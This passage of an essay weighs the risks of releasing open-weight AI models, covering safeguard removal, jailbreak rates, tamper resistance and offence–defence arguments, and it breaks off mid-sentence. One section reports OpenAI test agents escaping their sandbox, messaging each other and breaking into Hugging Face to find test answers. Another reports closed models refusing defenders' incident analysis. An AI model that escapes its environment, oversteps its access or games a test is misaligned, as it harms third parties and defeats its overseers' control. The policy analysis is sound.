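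In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. They accused Meta of releasing LLaMA with too little thought about spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and said it should have expected the leak. When they had asked for a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, ChatGPT refused but LLaMA wrote it.

The comparison between ChatGPT and LLaMA was a little unfair, because ChatGPT was a finished product and LLaMA was a raw model that nobody had trained to refuse requests. But Meta had released the raw model. It is hard to tell whether the release led to the fraud the senators feared, since nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own machines.

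Meta responded to the leak by giving up on restricting access. On 18 July 2023 it released Llama 2 for anyone to download, including most businesses, under a licence with some conditions. This time it also published chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests, after more than 350 people had tried to provoke bad answers from them. These versions addressed the example the senators had raised. But Meta also published the raw models, so anyone who disliked the refusals could build on those instead.

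Llama 2 was more open than LLaMA in one respect, but Meta disclosed less about its training data. The LLaMA paper had listed its training data, including the pirated books from the Pile, and authors who sued Meta that July used the list as evidence. The Llama 2 paper says only that the data came from publicly available sources. Disclosing training data makes a developer easier to sue, and companies have noticed. *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* (Kaffee and Longpre, 2025) reports that in 2022 most of the models downloaded from Hugging Face came with meaningful information about their training data, and that by 2025 fewer than 40% did.

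### What users of open models believe

The leak also gave a name to r/LocalLLaMA, the Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. The study *Open AI in the Wild* draws on more than 52,000 posts from March 2023 to January 2025, with a close reading of 134 of the busiest. One researcher did all the coding, and frequent posters on such a forum are keener than most users. But the study is a good record of how enthusiasts talk to each other.

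The purists disagree about what makes a model open source. Some say that others must be able to rebuild it, so the developer must publish the data and training code. Others start from ordinary software licences, which have never required a program's icons or other added files to be open. They treat weights as another such file and conclude that open code for running the model is enough. That reading would make the label nearly worthless, since the weights determine how a model behaves.

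Pragmatists think the argument is a distraction. One called the training materials of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anyone can afford to retrain it, whereas anyone can use the weights. Pragmatists know Meta had business reasons for releasing its models, and mostly don't mind as long as the releases continue. They describe most people's situation accurately, but their position leaves people dependent on companies that could stop releasing models at any time.

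Users' reasons for running their own models are mostly practical. A company can change a hosted model without warning and break the work that depends on it. One user ran a local model in therapy so that patients' details never left the building, and another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home would cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest online service. Many also disliked having their requests refused, and compared a heavily filtered model to a dull knife. But users also complained that open models were hard to install and usually weaker than closed ones.

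The forum's politics are closer to the cypherpunks than to Stallman. Members described safety rules as a way for big companies to shut out competitors, and some welcomed open releases because nobody can enforce a law against a file that has already been widely copied. They worried little about misuse, arguing that bad actors will exist whatever models are available. That is true, but the number of people who act badly also depends on how easy it is. Before 2022, few people made convincing fake sexual images of classmates because it took skill and time.

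## The objection that released weights can be misused and never recalled

Some members of r/LocalLLaMA welcomed open weights because no government or company can take them back, and critics object to them for the same reason. On 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that open source models were on "a very dangerous path" as they grew. A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but once a developer has published the weights, Amodei said, the matter is "entirely out of your hands" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO and Academic Leaders*). Yoshua Bengio, another witness, asked for careful evaluation of dangerous abilities before any release.

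Amodei (2023), in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, stressed a substantial risk that within two or three years AI would supply the steps most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. Later that year Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest academic case for the objection in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They argued that some models might soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could achieve much of what people want from openness in other ways.

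The argument has four premises:

1. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can withdraw every copy.
2. People who have the weights can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Without its safeguards, the model lets some people do serious harm that they couldn't do otherwise.
4. Nothing that anyone does after the release makes up for this.

If all four are true of a model, its developer shouldn't publish the weights. The argument doesn't apply to all open releases, because a model that can't help anyone do much harm is no threat however many copies exist. Amodei accepted this in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, in which he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and denied that the company had ever asked for a ban.

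### Copies beyond recall

Hardly anyone disputes that developers can't recall published weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this among five properties that set open-weight models apart. The others are wider access, greater customisability, the ability to run on users' own machines, and the developer's inability to monitor use. Well-known supporters of openness helped write it, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative. The paper traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties. Running a model locally, for example, lets a hospital keep patients' records private but also lets a scammer hide a fraud.

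Websites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still make copies of a model harder to find by taking them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A more determined person can look on file-sharing networks, where LLaMA spread after its leak.

Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, thinks critics overrate the alternative of keeping weights private. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he argues that a company can cut off only its customers, because that power comes from its contracts, and that the people Amodei fears "were never customers". They can use a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot, or one of the two million others on Hugging Face.

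Krikorian is right that Anthropic can't switch off somebody else's model. But criminals sign up for hosted services, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports of banning them. If the strongest models are all closed, a banned user has to use a weaker one. The usefulness of bans therefore depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### Removing the safeguards

Developers lose some safeguards when they release a model's weights. Monitoring, filters and user bans all require control over access, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. By September 2025 Hugging Face hosted thousands of models whose original refusals had been removed, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel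 in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Hundreds of them were derived from gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released only the month before.

Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The non-profit SaferAI gave a series of hacking and sensitive biology tasks to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

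Z.ai followed it in August with GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. They published this on the website of Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a government body that doesn't sell models, had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2. It reported that GLM-5.2 would help develop working exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open models, but CAISI added that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards.

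Safeguards on closed models also fail. The research group Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards on almost any subject, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, which developers can't do with weights they have already released.

Researchers are therefore looking for tamper resistance, or protection that survives further training. Methods that make a finished model forget dangerous knowledge haven't worked well, and the best of them withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which were trained on data with the dangerous biology filtered out, resisted far longer. The most resistant of them combined this filtering with safeguards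 added after training.

In October 2026 a new paper challenged this result. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a cheap way to make an ordinary, unfiltered model look just as resistant, by writing the same model in a different numerical form. A toy example shows how this can happen:

- Suppose a model has a single weight, 6, and multiplies its input by that weight.
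- Someone rewrites the weight as 0.1 × 60 and lets training adjust only the 60. The model gives exactly the same answers as before.
- Any change to the 60 now has a tenth of the effect on the answer. Ordinary training makes smaller adjustments to numbers that have less effect, so the adjustment is also a tenth of the size.
- The model therefore changes 100 times more slowly, although it knows exactly as much as before.

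If something like this explains the filtered models' resistance, the resistance doesn't come from missing knowledge, and filtering may give little or no lasting protection. Filtering might still help in other ways, for example by making a model less useful to someone who never retrains it. But *Deep Ignorance* was the best evidence that a developer could publish weights with lasting protection, and that evidence now looks much weaker.

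Amodei mentions another approach, modular training, which Anthropic has worked on with the company AE Studio. Such methods are meant to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model, so that the developer can leave that part out of the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists tamper resistance among the main unsolved problems, because existing safeguards typically fail against the many changes that people with the weights can make.

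### How much a model adds

People use open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The evidence about biological misuse, the danger Amodei stressed, is more mixed.

The best experiment took place in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models while carrying out a series of biology procedures. The participants averaged less than 5 on a 30-point scale of laboratory experience. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, which was not a significant difference.

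The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to worry about. The trial counts against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a novice into a competent laboratory worker. But leading models have improved a great deal since then, and the trial can't show what a trained biologist would gain.

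AI helps beginners much more when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology questions and coding problems with both helpful and harmful uses. The paper's figure of a 4.16 times improvement is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose a little less than fourfold. Beginners with AI often did about as well as experts, but on one long virology test they did no better than beginners without it. The two studies are compatible, since knowing the right answer is only part of getting an experiment to work. A laboratory trial is better evidence about weapons than a quiz, but AI could still help someone who has the practical skills and lacks only the answers.

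OpenAI tried to measure the worst case before publishing gpt-oss. In July 2025 it postponed the release for more safety tests, in which its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful tasks, as a skilled attacker might, and compared it with other models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on a test of practical laboratory know-how, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Two Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek and Moonshot, did about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add to the biological abilities already available, but not substantially, and published the model in August.

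The comparison supports OpenAI's decision, since an attacker who couldn't get gpt-oss could have used DeepSeek's model instead. It is less reassuring about open models in general, because anyone could already download a model that scored nearly as well as an expert on this test. Hong and colleagues' trial suggests that such scores overstate what a beginner can do with the model.

### What people can do after a release

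Other safeguards can sometimes make up for a release, depending largely on what an attacker needs besides the model. A biological attack needs physical materials, so Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A hacker needs a machine with a security flaw, and its owner can install a fix. Someone making fake sexual images needs only a gaming PC and a photograph of the victim. Websites can remove the images they find, but usually after the harm has begun.

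Governments can also act on the companies around a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a developer has lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. A model as large as Kimi K3 is easier to control this way than one that runs on a laptop, because few people own the hardware it needs.

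A more careful version of the objection is that these responses take longer than attackers need. A company can write a software fix in a day, but some popular sites were still vulnerable to Heartbleed almost two months after its announcement. Whether defenders gain enough from open models to offset this is a separate dispute.

### The marginal-risk reply

Defenders of open releases most often reply that critics describe what a model can do without asking what it adds to what is already available. For example, a model may explain how a virus spreads, but so does Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues developed this reply into a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates compared with a stated alternative, such as web search, older software or a closed model. They applied it to two example threats, one of which was the use of AI to search automatically for security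 flaws in software.

| Step | What the analyst asks | Automated search for software flaws, as of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to attack |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Serious: attackers already have free tools for this and need only one flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Several layers of protection, searches by defenders, rewards for people who report flaws |
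| Added risk | What do open models add? | No known case of criminals succeeding with them; a closed service would also struggle to tell attackers from defenders |
| Ease of defence | Can people protect themselves against what is new? | Yes: defenders can use AI as well, and they have better access to their own systems |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What could make the answer wrong? | It assumes that defenders keep better tools and use them, and that stronger models don't shift the balance much |

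Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low, but when they followed the same steps for sexual images of people who hadn't consented, they found the marginal risk considerable and good defences hard to find. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models could make them of a particular person, and someone with no skill could use a model that others had adapted for the purpose.

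The method makes it harder for people to talk past each other. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. They added that this doesn't make the six studies wrong, but it does mean that the studies didn't, on their own, show that open models had increased the risk. The incomplete analyses don't show that the risk is low either, though people who defend open models sometimes cite the paper as if they did.

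Kapoor and colleagues also admit that the method can't be used to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits. It covers only known threats, and they left aside the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

Comparing a model with other open-weight models, as OpenAI partly did for gpt-oss, makes sense for a single decision, but each release raises the baseline for the next. If every developer publishes a model 5% more capable than the best one already available, each can truthfully say it added little, yet after twenty releases the best open model is more than two and a half times as capable as it was at the start (1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65). Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's standard "a moving target" for a similar reason. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would show the accumulated change, but it would also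 make the latest developer answerable for what earlier ones had done.

### What low risk today says about stronger models

Critics mainly answer the marginal-risk argument by saying that it applies only to the models available when it was made. A finding of low risk in early 2024 concerned models like Llama 2, and it doesn't justify releasing much better ones. Kapoor and colleagues agree, and recommend repeating the analysis as models improve.

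*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests run in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the model's weights. In the first, K3 tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed this on 20 of the 41 on average. In the second, K3 attacked a simulated company network, which required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no staff or software defending it, so a real company would be a harder target.

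*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites the K3 results as a sign that the alarm about open models may exceed the threat. That was a reasonable reading of K3, but three weeks after those results, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and reported that it scored 54.4% on the Chrome test, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2. The best closed model in the comparison, Claude Mythos 5, scored 78%.

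The research institute Epoch AI then gave GLM-5.3 a more realistic task. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in its source code before the corrected browser reaches users, and a fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

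Researchers ran this test, so it is evidence of ability rather than of crime. Writing an attack for a flaw that someone else has found also differs from searching for new flaws, which is what Kapoor and colleagues assessed, and they had warned against treating all cyber threats as one. There is some evidence of real attacks as well. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that open weights made the difference. Still, the 2024 judgement depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't shift the balance much, which is no longer a safe assumption.

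### How far open models lag

If open models are far behind closed ones, people have time to learn what a new ability can do and prepare for it before anyone can download a model that has it. Researchers usually measure this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a set of tests.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure, from 3 December 2026, using an index that combines many tests. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open model, so K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

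Epoch AI has measured the lag of open-weight models on its own index of general ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) measures their lag in hacking skills.

| Measurement | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
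| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

These gaps are mostly shorter than the six months to a year that *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites from another 2025 Epoch AI estimate, and much shorter than some older estimates. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 finding of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. For hacking, AISI had measured 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The rows come from different tests, so October's higher hacking figure doesn't prove that the gap widened after July.

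The true lag may be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Raschka's three months into nearly six. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is. The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months, because Chinese developers are finding it harder to rent advanced chips and distill American models.

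*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to find a substitute for a withheld model, and from the time it takes to carry out an attack or put a defence in place. Someone who can already get past a closed model's safeguards hardly has to wait, while someone without the money or skill to run a large open model may wait much longer than that lag. But money is becoming less of an obstacle. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

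### Between full release and none

Few people in this dispute want to publish everything or nothing, and most practical proposals concern where to draw the line. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers of conditions that become stricter as models become more capable. A developer could publish a weak model freely, but would have to show that a stronger one was safe under current conditions or add safeguards. It might offer the weights of the most dangerous models only to verified users for approved purposes. At present each developer decides for itself. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss's release, without comparable tests.

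California's SB 1047 based its threshold on computing power and cost, which are easy to check but are poor indicators of what a model can do. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2 rather than building a new model from scratch, and its score on the Chrome test more than doubled. A threshold based on tests of dangerous abilities would have caught this increase if somebody had run the tests.

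For an open-weight model, those tests have to cover the versions other people could make by modifying it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that developers should consider the whole range of these versions and give auditors full access to the weights. It treats worst-case testing as necessary before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported doing such testing before release.

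The case for testing first is that a developer can publish a model later but can't unpublish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release would bring the world 60 units of benefit, that waiting six months for tests would reduce that benefit by 10 units, and that a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm.

- If the chance of a disaster is 5%, publishing now is worth 60 − 50 = 10 units on average. Testing first and publishing only if the model is safe is worth 0.95 × 50 = 47.5.
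- If the chance is 0.5%, publishing now is worth 60 − 5 = 55 units, and testing first is worth 0.995 × 50, or about 50.

With these numbers, testing is the better choice whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1%. This calculation assumes that the tests find the danger and that nobody else publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. If someone else would, waiting helps much less, which is why many defenders of openness are not persuaded by arguments about a single developer.

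Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards and let selected security partners use it in controlled conditions. Z.ai admitted that it would lose control of the model once it released the weights. The delay gave the partners time to find and report flaws, but two weeks is very little time for the owners of affected software to fix them. The delay doesn't seem to have strengthened the safeguards much either, judging by Fasano and colleagues' results a month later.

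Anthropic gave defenders a longer head start with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It never published the weights, and in April 2026 it offered the model only to trusted organisations that protect important software. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Handing the weights themselves to approved people is riskier. Meta did this with LLaMA, and the weights leaked within about a week.

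Seger and colleagues recommend identifying what people want from openness and finding a safer way to provide it. If the aim is outside scrutiny, a developer can give selected researchers deep access to a model or pay people who find faults in it. This works well for safety research but doesn't give users independence from the developer, which is a large part of what r/LocalLLaMA's members want.

Amodei now proposes mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. Smaller models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the tests, not prior assumptions, should determine whether open models are more dangerous. The rule would burden Anthropic too, although companies that keep their weights can pass more easily because they can rely on monitoring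 and filters. The US government's voluntary framework for reviewing models for cyber risk covers certain closed models but reportedly excludes open ones, which is nearly the opposite of what the objection implies.

A testing rule in one country would do little about weights published in another, and Amodei concedes that his proposal would need China's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

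## Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more

Tests before release can show a model's abilities, but not whether attackers or defenders will gain more once everyone has it. In 2015 Altman expected many AIs to keep bad actors in check, which assumes that defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Scholars of international relations call this question the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending. They have used the idea to study weapons such as the machine gun.

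In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people trying to stop them. They left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so a finding that it helps attackers more wouldn't by itself justify secrecy.

### What tips the balance

Publication helps attackers less if they would have learned the same thing anyway, on their own or from each other, or if they lack the money, equipment or skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply a discovery but not to make it. Which attackers these are depends on what researchers publish. A new idea mostly helps experts who had nearly reached it, while model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model themselves.

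Defenders gain if the knowledge is new to them, someone uses it to look for a solution, and a solution exists and reaches the people who need it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and each building's owner would have had to pay for new locks.

Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard the common argument that another group will soon publish the same thing, and ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This answers EleutherAI's inevitability argument, but the advice is hard to follow when the field includes companies in another country.

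The framework gives very different answers for a flaw in a web browser and for research on making a virus more dangerous.

| Question | Flaw in a browser | Engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find out anyway? | Often, since new flaws keep turning up | Seldom, since few people could do the research |
| Can they use what they learn? | Easily, if someone publishes attack code | Only with laboratory skill and materials |
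| Is there a good defence? | Yes, a patch that removes the flaw, often within weeks | Sometimes a vaccine or treatment, after much longer |
| How does the defence reach people? | Automatic updates | Factories, clinics and millions of injections |

Nearly all the considerations favour telling the public about the browser flaw once the developer has had time to write a patch. Attackers need laboratory skill to misuse research on the virus, which holds them back, but publishing it does little for defenders if no vaccine follows. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, researchers had looked for an HIV vaccine for more than thirty years without success.

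Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI would usually be harder to defend against than software flaws, because it often exploits people's habits. They described criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is a useful habit that nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes helps only partly, because attackers can discard the fakes it catches and use the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that a significant fraction of AI publications would help misuse more than security.

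Wide access should help defenders most in cybersecurity, because software can be patched. But a model that is good at hacking reveals flaws in many programs at once, and someone has to fix them all.

### What 2026 has shown in cybersecurity

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company finds 50 flaws a week and can fix 40. Its backlog grows by 10 a week. If AI doubles the finds to 100 and the company still fixes 40, the backlog grows by 60 a week, and an attacker with the same model can find flaws that are still waiting. The paper concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough, and that companies also need to fix them faster, choose the most dangerous first and make their systems less dependent on one another. The organisations that are finding flaws with Claude Mythos Preview face this problem. On 14 July the White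 House announced a clearinghouse to check such findings and pass them to the people who run critical systems, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*

Attackers have become much quicker to exploit disclosed flaws. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that, in a public dataset of 3,549 flaws known to have been exploited, the median time between a flaw's disclosure and the first trusted exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. The paper cautions that this doesn't prove AI was the cause. The latest figures are probably too low, because the data can include a flaw disclosed in 2026 only if someone exploited it within months.

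It is less clear how much AI has changed the number of attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has mainly made existing methods faster or larger in scale, and that part of the recorded increase in attacks may come from better detection. It also describes a lasting disadvantage for defenders. Attackers can tolerate many failures, but a hospital needs a security tool it can rely on, and there is no standard way to check AI tools. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that early polling of experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

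The best experimental evidence for defenders comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which set AI agents to attack and defend computer systems in live contests. When the defenders had to keep their services running, there was no statistically significant difference between their success and that of the attackers trying to break in. Multi-stage attacks often ran out of time because the contests lasted 15 minutes. The result shows that attackers don't always have the advantage, but it is weak evidence about who has it outside a contest, where attackers can take weeks.

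### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing several of its models, with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model the company never meant to release was mainly responsible. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and left each other messages in a shared software service. Some of them then searched Hugging Face's servers for the answers to the test.

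The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents obtained credentials for many internal systems, but the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test, according to an account quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents.

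Supporters of open models pointed to the company's response to the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its staff first sent the attack records to leading closed models through commercial services. The records were full of real attack commands, and the services' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company.

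Other accounts get parts of this wrong:

- Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, credits GLM-5.2 with stopping the attack. Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis. An alert system that uses an unnamed language model had flagged the intrusion, and the company closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.
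- In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, a software executive says the company couldn't access sufficiently capable closed models. It did have access to them. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part" of the work.

On 30 June, Anthropic had said it deliberately set its filters to block some requests that were probably harmless, The Stack reports. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures", and advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further. He said that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open source is the quickest way to provide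 them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*.

The incident is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model that won't refuse them, and that running it locally protects their secrets. It is weaker evidence that they need a model as strong as the attacker's, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models at hacking but could still read the records. Hugging Face also had skilled staff and its own hardware, which many victims would not have.

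Closed developers could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack. Approved defenders would still depend on the company and its government for access. In June, when the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down its newest models, nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

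The attack counts against the idea that a model is safe because its developer has kept the weights private. The models were closed and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, so the attack isn't evidence against open weights. Anthropic later reviewed its own hacking tests and found that its models had reached the real systems of three organisations.

### The exchange of July 2026

On 24 July, eight days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Nvidia and its co-signers argued that when attackers use advanced AI, "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities". They said open models let many teams find and fix flaws. They also said that closed models can be breached or misused too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

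Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic that broad access does not necessarily help defenders more, and that the opposite was "at least as likely". He worried most about biology, where a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. He argued that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop and distribute covid vaccines.

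Amodei's covid example is fair, though the first vaccines arrived faster than his wording suggests. US regulators authorised one in December 2020, eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Vaccinating most of the world took much longer, and millions of people died in the meantime. The claim about attackers is more doubtful. If they need rare skills or materials as well as a model, controls on those materials can still stop them.

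The two sides were mostly discussing different dangers. The letter's argument about defenders covers cybersecurity but not biology, while Amodei's detailed example is biological. Both could be right, in which case whether wide access helps defenders more would depend on the model's abilities. A model good at finding software flaws but poor at biology would be a much better candidate for release than one with the opposite strengths.

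### What could settle it

Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to answer whether wide access helps defenders or attackers more. Such tests can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a hospital will install a patch. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists other things researchers would have to measure, such as how much harm comes from attackers who could act only because the release was public and easy to use.

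For software, the most useful measure is how long an attack exists before the fix is installed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly disclosed flaw and owners needed 40 days to install the fix, so systems were exposed for 10 days. If an open model cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the owners' time to 20, both sides are faster, but systems are exposed for 19 days. Defenders do better when they find a flaw first, because they can prepare the fix before anyone else knows about it.

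Researchers can look for such effects in records of disclosed software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for Claude Mythos Preview. It compares flaws disclosed by participating companies with those disclosed by other companies, and records who found each flaw and how long the software's maker knew about it before the public did. But the two groups differed from the start. The kinds of flaw that AI is good at finding make up 36.3% of the participants' disclosures and 19.8% of those from 26 comparison companies. The programme also gave the model only to defenders. To learn about wide access, researchers would have to make a similar comparison before and after an open release such as GLM-5.3, and separate its effect from that of better closed models.

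Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a real pandemic weapon, but researchers could repeat the 2025 laboratory trial, which tested only beginners, with trained biologists and harmless organisms. If biologists with a strong model did no better than those without one, Amodei's fear would be much less justified. If they did far better, the industry letter's argument would fail for biology even if it held for software.

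### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander expects open models to cause trouble but opposes restricting them yet. In his August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, he argues as follows:

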